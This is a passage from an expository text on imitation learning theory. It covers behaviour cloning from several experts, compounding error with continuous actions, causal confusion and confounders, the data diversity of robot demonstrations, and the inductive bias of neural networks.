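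The clone in the example still earns as much as the two operators do on average, so the cloning guarantee holds. In longer tasks, a clone can do worse than that average because it may copy one operator in one state and the other in the next. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues describe a car that learns from a fast driver and a safe driver, then drives fast in some states and cautiously in others.

Training a separate policy for each expert avoids the problem, but then each expert's recordings have to cover the whole task. The algorithm of Sheebaelhamd and colleagues shares data between experts where it can. It removes from the pooled data every state in which two experts took different actions, then trains one policy per expert on that expert's own recordings plus the remaining pooled data. If the experts disagree in 20 out of 1,000 states, the data needed from each expert grows with the 20 disputed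 states, and only the combined data has to grow with all 1,000.

The engineers must know which expert made each recording, and the guarantee assumes that every expert is Pareto-optimal. The benefit of sharing data between experts also depends on how much they agree. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that neighbouring Pareto-optimal policies are linked by a chain of others, each of which changes the action in one state. But experts with opposite priorities need not have neighbouring policies, and if they disagree in most states, sharing their data helps little.

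### Learners that choose by value

Some learners estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward that would follow if the expert took over afterwards, and use these estimates to choose their actions. They can ignore habits of the expert that don't affect the reward, but those habits may keep the expert in familiar states.

Suppose the corridor forks, and each passage leads to a room with two doors, one of which is correct. The operator always goes left and then takes the correct door. Both passages have a value of 1, because the operator would succeed after either. A learner that treats actions of equal value alike therefore goes right half the time. No recording shows the room on the right, so the learner has to guess which door is correct there. If it guesses wrong half the time, it fails in a quarter of its deliveries. More recordings of the operator would not reduce these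 failures, because the operator never goes right.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* proves a lower bound on loss for tasks with three states and two steps. The learner knows that one of two value functions is the expert's, and its policy can depend only on the values of those functions. For any number of expert trajectories, there is an environment in which the learner's expected loss is at least 1/4.

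Behaviour cloning would succeed in the forked corridor after one recording, by going left. The recordings are therefore sufficient, and the failure comes from restricting the learner to policies based on value. Even without this restriction, an offline learner that knows only a class of value functions can need a number of trajectories proportional to the number of states.

If the learner could interact with the operator, a single question in the room on the right would settle which door to take. The paper's algorithm, OVI, learns the steps of a task in order. At each step it uses the policy it has learned so far to reach new states, asks the expert what to do there, and then fits the policy for that step. The number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions and doesn't depend on the number of states.

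OVI may be useful when the learner's network is too small to represent the expert's policy. In the paper's tests on four simulated control tasks, the expert networks were 64 units wide and the learner networks were between 2 and 64 units wide. Behaviour cloning and DAgger did well at the full width but got worse as the learner networks shrank, while OVI did best overall. These tests used a simplified version of OVI with one policy for all steps, so they don't test the theorem directly.

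### Continuous actions

The regret bounds for a deterministic expert depend on how often the learner takes exactly the same action as the expert. If the action is a steering angle, the learner will almost never match it exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* gives an example in which n recordings reduce the error in the action to about 1/n, but the probability of an exact match stays at zero. The probability q of at least one difference per episode is then 1, so the bound R × q is useless because it stays at R no matter how many recordings the learner has.

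Tiny errors in the learner's actions might be harmless if their effects died out, so the paper's main theorem assumes conditions that look favourable. The expert is deterministic, and its actions vary smoothly with the state. The environment is also deterministic and smooth, and the effect of a small disturbance shrinks exponentially with or without the expert's control. The learner doesn't know how the environment responds to its actions. It must output a smooth policy that depends only on the current state, and any randomness in its actions must be the same in every state.

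Under these conditions, the learner's loss when deployed for H steps is, on some tasks, at least proportional to 1.05^H times the error a good learner can achieve on the expert's states. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is.

The proof uses two environments that produce identical recordings. For example, if the operator always keeps a robot on a straight line, the recordings don't show how the robot responds after drifting sideways. Close to the line, a smooth policy's correction is roughly a fixed multiple, a, of the drift. If the policy also copies the operator on the line, then for one setting of the paper's construction each step multiplies the drift by 1.2 + a in one environment and by a − 0.95 in the other. To shrink the drift, a would have to be below −0.2 in the first environment and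 above −0.05 in the second, so no value works in both. The best compromise, −0.125, increases the drift by 7.5% per step in either environment, so one millimetre becomes about 1.4 metres after 100 steps.

With no steering, the drift would die out in both environments. Accordingly, random steering did better than every learned policy in the paper's simulations of such a task. The clone also performed worse in use as training went on, even though its error on held-out expert data fell, so an engineer who checked only that error would have thought the clone was improving.

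Relaxing the restrictions on the learner's policy can help. A policy with a memory can use the drift's response to its last correction to identify which environment it is in. Another option is action chunking, in which the robot carries out several planned actions before observing the state again. In the simulations, clones using chunks of four or eight actions avoided the exponential growth, and the paper attributes this to the drift dying out within each chunk. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, also did better than plain cloning. Their randomness can depend on the state, which the theorem doesn't allow.

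None of these changes is enough in general if the environment can amplify a drift. The paper proves that in such environments with enough dimensions, the loss of every method that learns only from recordings can grow in proportion to 2^H, up to a fixed limit.

Recordings that cover more states can prevent this. The paper proves that if the expert corrects disturbances and the recorded states are sufficiently spread out, then for a given error on the expert's states, a smooth clone's loss grows only linearly with the horizon. Engineers could try to produce such recordings by adding small random jolts to the operator's steering, so that the robot leaves the line and the operator brings it back. They would have to record the operator's intended commands separately from the jolts, or the clone would learn the jolts too.

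## Cues that the demonstrations do not tell apart

Jolting the steering adds states that the operator would otherwise have avoided. But if two features of the corridor always change together, the recordings still don't show which one the operator was responding to.

Suppose the caretaker puts out a yellow sign whenever the floor is wet and removes it as soon as the floor dries. The robot can detect both the water and the sign. A policy assigns a speed to each of the four combinations, so a lookup table can hold 16 deterministic policies. The recordings contain only the two matching combinations, which leaves four policies:

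| Floor | Sign | Operator | Follow the floor | Follow the sign | Slow for either | Slow only for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | No | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Wet | Yes | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow |
| Dry | Yes | No recording | Fast | Slow | Slow | Fast |
| Wet | No | No recording | Slow | Fast | Slow | Fast |

Once the operator has shown each matching combination, a million more recordings would not rule out any of the four policies. All four have zero regret as long as the caretaker is reliable. If the floor is wet and the caretaker forgets the sign, two of them drive fast over it.

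A single demonstration in which the cues conflict can rule out policies that the million could not. If the operator goes slow on a wet floor with no sign, that rules out "follow the sign" and "slow only for both". If the engineers know that the operator attends to only one cue, that cue must be the floor. Otherwise, "slow for either" is also possible, and they need a second demonstration, on a dry floor with the sign out, to rule it out. One demonstration of each of the four combinations is a teaching set for the lookup table.

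### When the robot's own actions produce the cue

The sign misleads the robot only if the caretaker's habits change, but a cue that depends on the robot's own actions can mislead it even if nothing in the building has changed.

An operator might go fast in sections 1 to 7 and slow in sections 8 to 20, while the robot gets its own previous speed as an extra input. On the recordings, repeating the previous speed matches the operator in 18 of the 19 sections after the first, an error rate of about 5%. But in use, a robot that starts fast and only repeats its previous speed never slows down, so it takes all 13 slow sections at the wrong speed, an error rate of 65% over the 20 sections.

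Every delivery in these recordings includes one change of speed, which the copying policy fails to predict. A consistent learner would therefore reject that policy. A learner that only needs a low average error might still adopt it, because one wrong prediction per delivery hardly affects the average.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, called this failure causal misidentification: the clone treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause. Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light, and then fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is off. The same network with the dashboard hidden has to look at the road, and drives well.

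The experiments tested the idea on a car that has to climb a hill (MountainCar), a simulated one-legged robot and three Atari games. In one condition, the learner also saw the expert's previous action, either as an extra number in the state or as a digit drawn on the screen. In the other, random noise replaced the number, or the screen had no added digit. Both conditions used the same network design and the same demonstrations.

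All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. The rewards of policies without the cue approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies with the cue needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In the game Pong, the policy with the cue had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations than the policy without it, but received less reward when it played.

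A similar pattern appeared in results that de Haan and colleagues took from Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks to drive in the game GTA-V. Only one network received its car's recent positions as input.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

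The reported spread in collisions is nearly as large as the figures themselves, so the difference in collisions is less certain than it looks. Nobody planted a cue in this case, so it is better evidence that the problem arises naturally, but it doesn't prove that the network was copying its past actions.

### Finding the real cause by experiment

Statistical analysis of the demonstrations may not identify which variables cause the expert's actions. In the hill-climbing task, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each variable gave about the expert's action. The added cue gave 0.654 bits, which falls between the 0.377 and 0.707 bits given by the two real causes.

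A standard remedy is to measure how much information each variable adds about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. The two causes added 0.013 and 0.019 bits and the cue added 0.027, so by this test none of the three would appear to influence the expert. The test fails because the previous state and action determine the car's current position and speed, which therefore add almost no information even though the expert acts on them.

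De Haan and colleagues therefore added experiments to the recordings. Their method has three steps:

1. Train one network on the demonstrations while hiding a random selection of the state variables each time, and tell it which ones are hidden. With n variables, the network then contains 2ⁿ policies, one for each selection.
2. Gather new evidence about these policies. The learner can run a mixture of them and ask the expert about the states where they disagree most, or it can run individual policies for whole episodes and record the total reward.
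3. Use linear regression to estimate how much access to each variable helps, favour selections that score well, and output the best one.

The 30 variables that summarise an Atari screen have about a billion possible subsets. The regression needs only one weight per variable and a constant, but it assumes that the variables contribute independently.

In the hill-climbing and one-legged robot tasks, the learner identified the correct causes from trial runs within tens of episodes, and its rewards approached those of the clones that had never seen the cue. Expert queries closed part of the gap in both tasks. DAgger, which asks the expert about the states the learner reaches, needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards in the first task and tens of thousands in the second.

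The Atari results were weaker. Trial runs, which require somebody to score each episode, removed the effect of the cue in two of the three games and reduced it in the third. Expert queries did not work, and de Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward.

The method also depends on variables that separate causes from cues. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the three variables of the hill-climbing task by a random rotation, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165, and the reward with 30 trial runs fell from −137 to −145.

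Another approach lets the learner practise until its trajectories resemble the expert's. De Haan and colleagues tested one such method, generative adversarial imitation learning. On the one-legged robot, it performed about equally well with and without the cue, but took about 1,500 practice episodes. On the Atari games, it never did better than chance.

De Haan and colleagues note that Codevilla and colleagues had meanwhile found causal confusion in realistic driving. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) objects that the original experiments used simplified environments with a cue that the experimenters had added. It concentrates on the most common case, where the misleading cue is the previous action. Because that cue is known in advance, a simpler method works, which trains entirely on recordings without access to the environment.

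*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that decides which variables to hide from the learner. It requires engineers to be able to choose the state in which an episode starts, but it doesn't query the expert or use rewards. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm never hides a variable that influences the expert. It may leave some misleading cues visible, and they illustrated it on only two simple control tasks.

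### When the recording omits what the expert saw

Hiding variables can't help if the real cause is missing from the recordings. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a learner that studies drone footage of motorway traffic and has to control the acceleration of a car that is following another. The human driver watches the tail light of the car in front, which the footage doesn't show.

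In a simplified model, the front car brakes half the time, and the driver accelerates exactly when it isn't braking. A choice earns a reward of α, a positive number, if it suits the situation and 0 otherwise, so the driver always earns α. The clone's inputs don't show whether the front car is braking, so it copies only how often drivers accelerate. It accelerates at random half the time and earns 0.5α on average. No other learner with these inputs could do better, because accelerating always, never or at any random rate suits the situation half the time.

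A hidden cause can also be harmless. In another of their examples, an unrecorded slip determines whether the driver accelerates, and the reward depends only on the acceleration. The driver and the clone both accelerate 90% of the time, so they earn the same reward. The braking did harm because it affected the outcome directly as well as through the driver's choice. A hidden variable with both effects is called an unobserved confounder.

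Bareinboim and colleagues prove that cloning can match the expert's reward if there are no unobserved confounders and the learner's inputs include every recorded variable that directly affects the expert's actions. They also give a weaker condition based on a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. A backdoor path links an action to the outcome through a cause of the action. For example, when the front driver brakes, the tail light comes on, which affects the following driver, and the front car slows, which affects the distance between the two cars. The tail light is therefore on a backdoor path.

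Under the weaker condition, each action must pass one of two tests:

- The learner's inputs block every backdoor path between the action and the outcome.
- The action no longer affects the outcome once the learner takes the later actions.

If the footage showed the front car's speed at the moment of the decision, and braking affected the distance only through that speed, the clone could pass the first test without seeing the tail light. It would accelerate as often as human drivers do at each front-car speed, and the distances would be the same. The second test allows early mistakes that later actions make irrelevant. For example, a robot may start on the wrong side of the corridor if it chooses its side afresh before the only doorway that matters.

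If the learner can use everything that happened before each action, the condition is also necessary. If no choice of inputs satisfies it, every cloned policy does worse than the expert in some environment that fits the diagram.

The engineers have to supply the diagram from their own knowledge, because even unlimited footage would not determine it. In the tail-light model, the recordings show drivers accelerating half the time and the distance always turning out well. The recordings would look the same if drivers accelerated at random and the distance turned out well whatever they did, in which case the clone would lose nothing.

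Recent history can sometimes replace a missing variable. A few seconds of footage might show that the gap between the cars is closing, which suggests that the front car is braking. But the footage also shows what the driver has just been doing, and the learner can mistakenly rely on that to predict what the driver will do next.

Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, tries to get the benefit of history without this drawback. The expert sees some of the variables that the recordings omit, while other hidden variables act as noise that creates false correlations. Shao's method builds on instrumental variables, which affect the outcome only through the action.

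Shao explains the idea with air fares. Holidays raise both prices and sales, so more expensive tickets appear to sell better in the raw records. Fuel costs change the price without changing demand, so how sales change after fuel costs change shows the effect of price. When adapted to imitation, the method learns a policy that depends on history, with a guarantee on how quickly it improves with more data. Shao reports that it outperformed earlier methods in simulated ticket pricing and robot tasks, but warns that real data may not satisfy the strong assumptions that instrumental variables require.

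### Which demonstrations to collect

If engineers can set the cues themselves, varying them at random is an efficient way to tell them apart. Suppose the operator follows one of 30 yes-or-no cues, and coin flips set every cue before each demonstration. A policy that follows a wrong cue then has an even chance of matching the operator each time. The probability that it matches in all of ten demonstrations is 1/1,024, so the chance that any of the 29 wrong policies does so is below 3%.

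Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied Open X-Embodiment, which pools over a million episodes from separately collected datasets. In a simulator, three policies trained on this data were told to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead went to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different part of the data.

Xing and colleagues also reproduced the two-cue table with a real robot. They fine-tuned the policy π₀ on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and demonstrations of another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction with the camera at viewpoint A, it carried out the first instruction.

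Their theory measures the link between viewpoint and task on a scale from 0 to 1. For two equally large sets that share no viewpoints and no tasks, the link is

4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of viewpoints and tasks within each set, measured in bits. With one viewpoint and one task per set, C is 0 and the link is 1. With eight equally common viewpoints and eight equally common tasks per set, C is 12 and the link falls to 0.25.

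The formula divides by the total variety. In both cases, one can still tell from the viewpoint which set an episode belongs to, so a policy that uses the viewpoint to exclude half of the tasks still fits every recording. Variety within each set forces the robot to use the instruction to some extent, but only overlap between the sets produces demonstrations in which the cues conflict. If both sets used the same viewpoints equally often, the viewpoint would give no information about the task.

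The most systematic evidence for a robot with a single task comes from *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024). Lin and colleagues collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers, mainly of pouring from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. The first design varied the objects in a single environment, the second varied the environments with the same object, and the third paired each of 32 environments with its own object. In each design, they trained policies on 1 to 32 objects, environments or pairs, using between 1/32 and all of the demonstrations.

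Testers who didn't know which policy was running scored each one on objects or in environments absent from its training data. Policies trained with eight objects scored 0.81 out of 1 for pouring and 0.80 for the mouse task. Policies trained in eight environments scored 0.69 and 0.60, which suggests that new environments are harder to handle than new objects. The comparison is rough, because Lin and colleagues warn that scores from separate rounds of testing aren't directly comparable.

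Their raw scores also show what happens when the total number of demonstrations stays roughly constant. The table gives the results for new environments with new objects:

| Environment-object pairs | Pouring, about 230 demonstrations | Pouring, about 450 | Pouring, about 900 | Mouse, about 230 | Mouse, about 450 | Mouse, about 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.59 | – | 0.38 | 0.39 | – |
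| 8 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 32 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

With eight pairs, quadrupling the demonstrations did not improve performance in either task. With about 900 demonstrations, spreading them over 32 pairs instead of eight raised the pouring score from 0.63 to 0.84. But with only 230 demonstrations, 32 pairs (about seven demonstrations each) did worse than 16, so variety can't replace repetition entirely. Each score comes from a single trained policy, so small differences may be due to chance in training.

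Adding demonstrations with the same objects in the same environments soon stopped helping. In a further test with 16 environments and four objects in each, going from 400 to 6,400 demonstrations changed the pouring score from 0.78 to 0.73 and left the mouse score at 0.63. Lin and colleagues recommend using as many environments as possible, with one object in each and about 50 demonstrations per environment-object pair. With 32 pairs, this gave average success rates between 85% and 92.5% on four tasks. Four people collected all the data for two of these tasks in one afternoon. Some individual results were poor, such as a 40% success rate for pouring in one of the eight test environments.

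They also fitted a power law to the scores. It predicts that the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs to reach a score of 0.99. They did not test this prediction, which extrapolates from six points with at most 32 pairs each.

Using one object per environment, as recommended, shows each object against only one background. This didn't cause the same problem as the two viewpoints for Lin and colleagues because they had only one task at a time, so the background couldn't reveal which task to perform. They also moved the objects and the gripper between demonstrations, so the background didn't reveal where to reach either. A robot with several tasks needs each task demonstrated in several environments, or it can again learn to choose the task from its surroundings instead of the instruction. Where collecting more data is impractical, Xing and colleagues report that carefully chosen alterations to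 existing recordings also made π₀ less dependent on such shortcuts, in simulation and on real robots.

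## Neural networks as the policy class

Lin and colleagues trained robots on about 1,600 demonstrations per task, and the robots succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts with objects and in rooms that were not in the training data. Their policies were neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable weights. Guarantees based on the number of policies in a class imply that 1,600 demonstrations should have been far too few.

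In a network with 100 million 16-bit weights, each weight has 65,536 possible values. The natural logarithm of 65,536 is 11.09, so ln|Π| is about 1.1 billion if every setting of the weights counts as a policy. The regret bound for a deterministic expert is 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ)/n, where R is the range of the total reward and n is the number of trajectories. Reducing the bound to a tenth of R requires about 89 billion trajectories, which an operator recording one delivery a minute would need around 170,000 years to collect.

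With 1,600 trajectories, the bound limits the regret to about 5.5 million times R. No policy can lose more than R, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it holds for every policy. The comparison with the robots is loose, because the bound doesn't cover continuous actions or tests in new rooms. But both differences make the robots' task harder than the one in the bound, so they don't explain why the robots needed so much less data.

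Counting policies instead of weight settings would lower the total, but not by enough. For example, swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of 1,000 units therefore has 1,000! equivalent orderings, but the logarithm of 1,000! is about 5,900, which is negligible next to 1.1 billion.

Removing every duplicate would not help either if the network can memorise its data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which networks fitted randomly labelled photographs perfectly. If a network can fit any assignment of two actions to n recorded states, its class contains at least 2ⁿ policies, and ln|Π| is at least 0.69n. The bound on the error rate, (ln|Π| + ln(1/δ))/n, is then above 69%, which is higher than the 50% error rate expected from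 tossing a coin. A network with spare capacity could also take either action in a state that the data don't show, much like a lookup table, so whatever it gets right there comes from its inductive bias.

### Drawing weights at random until they fit

The counting bound covers every consistent learner, including one that searches for the worst policy that still fits. Nobody trains networks that way, so a bound that covers only the policies a learner is likely to pick would be more useful. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) analyses a learner that gives the network random weights, checks whether it answers every training example correctly, and starts again if it doesn't. This procedure, called guess and check, is far too slow for practical use, but its errors are easy to bound.

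Let p be the target's prior mass, the probability that random weights produce a network that always agrees with the target. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, guess and check returns a network with an error rate below ε if

n > (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

This bound differs from the counting bound mainly in having ln(1/p) in place of ln|Π|. The learner needs 1/p attempts on average to find a network that matches the target, and it stops there at the latest, because that network fits any data the target could produce. One could therefore list about 1/p random networks before seeing any data, and the learner would almost always choose from that list or one not much longer. The earlier argument about how long a wrong policy keeps fitting the data then applies to the list instead of the whole class.

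If all policies were equally probable, p would be 1/|Π| and the new bound would be no better. It helps only when many more weight settings produce the target policy than produce most other policies. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with a language in which the computer stops at the word END and ignores the rest. Suppose the delivery robot's program is a random string of 1,000 bits, and the operator's policy takes 30 bits to write, including END. The other 970 bits can be anything, so at least one string in 2³⁰ gives the operator's policy. With ε = δ = 0.05, guess and check needs about 640 demonstrations, whereas the bound from counting all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings is about 13,900.

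Neural networks have a similar redundancy, because a unit's incoming weights make no difference if all its outgoing weights are zero. Suppose a network has 100 inputs, one layer of 10,000 units, one output and 8-bit weights, and that a network with ten units could reproduce the expert's choices. The large network matches the expert if ten of its units copy the small network and the other 9,990 have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes 11,000 weights and leaves 999,000 free, so ln(1/p) is at most 61,000, while the logarithm of the number of settings is 5.6 million.

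Guess and check thus needs less data when a small adequate network exists, even if its size is unknown. The reduction is smaller in deeper networks, where the data requirement falls very roughly to the geometric mean of what the large and small networks would need by counting. The requirement falls further if each unit has its own scale factor, because setting that one number to zero switches the unit off.

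For real tasks, nobody knows the size of the smallest adequate network. Buzaglo and colleagues therefore worked backwards from ResNet18, an image classifier with an error rate of about 30% on a standard collection of photographs. Their bound would account for that error rate if a network an eighth as wide, with about 241,000 parameters, could label every photograph correctly. They say they can't directly check whether such a network exists.

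Their theorem concerns independent examples with two possible answers. The argument carries over to a deterministic expert's trajectories if each whole trajectory counts as one example and any departure from the expert counts as an error. For 1,600 trajectories to guarantee a regret of at most R/10 with 95% confidence, p would have to be at least about 10⁻⁶⁵. That is far larger than the share of a single setting of 100 million 16-bit weights, about 1 in 10^480,000,000. But nobody could test by random drawing whether p reaches 10⁻⁶⁵, because no computer could make 10⁶⁵ draws.

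### The policies that random weights favour

Like the old bound, the new one applies only to states from the expert's distribution. The dry week included no wet floors, so the learner's behavior on them depends on which of the remaining policies guess and check returns. It returns each one in proportion to its prior mass.

Suppose the robot has the smallest possible network. Its input x is 1 if the floor is wet and 0 if it is dry, and the robot goes slow when w·x + b is positive. Guess and check draws the weights w and b independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. On a dry floor only b matters, so the dry-week recordings rule out every draw with a positive b. On a wet floor the robot goes slow only if w + b is positive, which holds for a quarter of the remaining draws. Guess and check therefore returns "always fast" 75% of the time and the operator's policy 25% of the time.

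If the engineers code a dry floor as −1 instead of 0, the chances become 50% each. The new coding changes only how the weights map onto policies. The recordings and the four policies that the network can express stay the same.

In larger networks, random weights tend to produce simple functions. Mingard and colleagues measured complexity by the share of inputs for which a small change would alter the network's answer. On handwritten digits, the functions that random weights were likely to produce were simpler and made fewer errors on new images. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that increasing the typical size of the initial random weights made complex functions much more likely, and that networks trained from those weights performed worse on new data.

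A preference for simple policies helps if the expert follows a simple rule. But it would not correct the robot that learned from demonstrations recorded in a dry week, because "always fast" is simpler than "fast on dry floors, slow on wet ones".

### Whether training resembles random drawing

Engineers train networks by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly changes each one slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Most use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each change from a small batch of examples. The bound for guess and check is relevant to trained networks only if SGD selects policies in a similar way.

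Mingard and colleagues tested this by training a network with two layers of 1,024 units to tell even digits from odd ones. They trained it on 10,000 images until it classified all of them correctly. They did this a million times from different random weights and recorded how each trained network labelled 100 further images. For comparison, they approximated guess and check by treating a wide random network as a known probability distribution over functions, and drew a million labellings from this approximation.

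There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images as even or odd, yet the same few dozen accounted for 90% of the probability under both training and random draws. The two methods' probabilities for a given labelling typically differed by less than a factor of ten. Trained networks got 1.88% of the test images wrong on average, compared with 1.61% for random draws. Mingard and colleagues found a similar correlation for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radio measurements of the ionosphere, and with several variants of SGD. They conclude that the way weights map onto functions is the main source of a network's inductive bias, and that the details of SGD have a smaller effect.

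Chiang and colleagues actually ran guess and check and found that the resulting networks did as well as trained ones. But Buzaglo and colleagues note that this experiment isn't possible with more than a few dozen training examples.

For imitation learning, the largest gap in this evidence is that Mingard and colleagues took their test images from the same collection as the training images. Their result supports random drawing as a rough guide to what a network does in states like those the expert visited. It doesn't show that random drawing and gradient descent agree in other states, and they disagree for the robot with two weights. If a dry floor is coded as 0, the gradient for w is zero on all the dry-week recordings, so gradient descent leaves w at its initial value and pushes b further and further below zero. After long enough training, almost every run produces a robot that goes fast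 on wet floors, compared with 75% of random draws.

With the −1 coding, the two methods agree. Each training step raises w by as much as it lowers b, so their sum, which determines the speed on a wet floor, never changes. Half of the runs therefore end with a policy that goes slow on wet floors and half with one that goes fast, depending on their initial weights.

The methods can also differ on data like the training set. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) studied matrix factorization, a simplified setting in which the learner builds a table of numbers by multiplying matrices of weights. They proved that guess and check generalises worse as the matrices get wider, and that gradient descent does better. To their knowledge, this is the first proof of such a difference. They also proved that guess and check improves as the number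 of matrices grows, so whether a network needs gradient descent to generalise may depend on its shape.

Buzaglo and colleagues show that, with enough data, networks with a high error rate are usually a tiny fraction of those that fit the training data, and this fraction shrinks exponentially as the data grow. Gradient descent would have to be strongly biased towards these networks to produce one that does badly on the expert's states. Buzaglo and colleagues leave open when that might happen, so their theorem doesn't guarantee that a trained network will do well on those states.

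### When a simpler, less accurate solution wins

Every candidate policy discussed so far matches all the demonstrations. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that training may also prefer a solution that fits the data less well. They use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour.

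The theory concerns the Bayesian posterior, which gives each weight setting a probability proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood. This is like guess and check, except that a poor fit makes a setting less probable instead of excluding it. A solution's share of the posterior depends on its loss and on how many nearby settings work almost as well. The local learning coefficient depends on the number of these neighbours, and is lower for simpler solutions because they have more.

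Suppose a simple solution's average loss per demonstration is higher by Δℓ, and its coefficient is lower by Δλ. After n demonstrations, and leaving out smaller terms,

ln(odds in favour of the simple solution) = Δλ × ln n − Δℓ × n.

The advantage of simplicity grows with the logarithm of n, while the penalty for a poorer fit grows with n itself. The accurate solution is therefore more probable once n is large enough, but the simple one can be more probable over a wide range of smaller n.

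In the corridor, suppose one demonstration in a thousand shows a wet floor. The simple solution goes fast everywhere with 99% probability, and the accurate one takes the operator's action everywhere with 99% probability. The simple solution's log loss is then about 4.6 higher on each wet-floor demonstration, or 0.0046 higher averaged over all demonstrations. If its coefficient is lower by 5, it remains more probable until there are about 10,000 demonstrations, around ten of them on wet floors. A learner that kept only deterministic policies matching every demonstration would have discarded "always fast" after the first wet-floor demonstration. The difference of 5 is made up, and the formula is accurate only for large n, so the example illustrates the effect but doesn't estimate its size.

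Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights. As evidence that it can behave similarly to a process that does, they cite Carroll and colleagues, who trained transformers (the type of network used in language models) on regression problems. The transformers first approached a general solution and only later moved to a more complex one that relied on memorising the training tasks. Only the simpler solution generalised, so a preference for simplicity can help or hinder the engineers.

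They also argue that two networks with the same training loss can compute their answers in different ways, and so act differently in new situations. For example, one robot might watch for water while another watches for the caretaker's yellow sign. D'Amour and colleagues had earlier called this problem underspecification, meaning that the training data do not determine a unique solution.

### Training 278 models on the same data

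Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, measured how far models trained on the same data can diverge. They invented code names for 5,175 cities and trained 278 small transformers on statements about them, such as the distance between two cities. The statements never gave a city's coordinates, so the cities' locations could be inferred only from the relations between them. The models differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the order of the training data.

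Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on correct answers to a new kind of question. Each question named four cities, and the answer was the angle between the line joining the first two and the line joining the last two. In the training questions, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test questions mixed the two groups. In imitation-learning terms, the fine-tuning data were the demonstrations, and the mixed questions were states absent from them.

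Before fine-tuning, the final losses of all 278 models were within 5% of each other. After fine-tuning, the median model was correct to within 10 degrees on 89% of new questions of the kind it had trained on. On mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%.

Random guessing would score 6%, and always giving the most common angle would score 10%. Models whose earlier training had never related the two groups of cities scored up to 20%, so Yang and Park counted only scores above 20.5% as evidence that a model had learned to relate them. Of the 278 models, 216 scored no higher than that, 47 scored between 20.5% and 30%, 12 scored between 30% and 40%, and three scored at least 40%.

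The range from 7% to 50% spans the extremes of a large group, so it overstates the difference between two typical models. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, the standard deviation between models was only 3.6 percentage points. Most models failed on mixed questions, and a few did much better.

Small differences in loss did not explain this. Yang and Park returned 266 models to the point where each first reached the same loss, to within about half a percent, and fine-tuned them from there. Their accuracy on mixed questions still ranged from 8% to 45%. Choosing models by their loss would not have identified the good ones either. The 27 models with the lowest loss included only two of the best 15, about as many as a random choice would.

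The randomness in fine-tuning mattered less. In the sample of 43, differences between the models before fine-tuning accounted for 74% of the variance in accuracy.

To find out what set the good models apart, Yang and Park intervened in the models' internal states, the numbers a network computes between its input and output. In a separate version of the setup, they supplied each city's true coordinates to these states during training. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. Supplying other cities' coordinates left it at 17%, so the improvement came from the correct map and not merely from the extra input.

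They also tried to improve two weak models by making them copy a strong one, as the table shows.

| Treatment | First weak model | Second weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 9.6% | 7.5% |
| Copying the strong model's predictions | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Copying the strong model's internal states | 28.0% | 27.1% |

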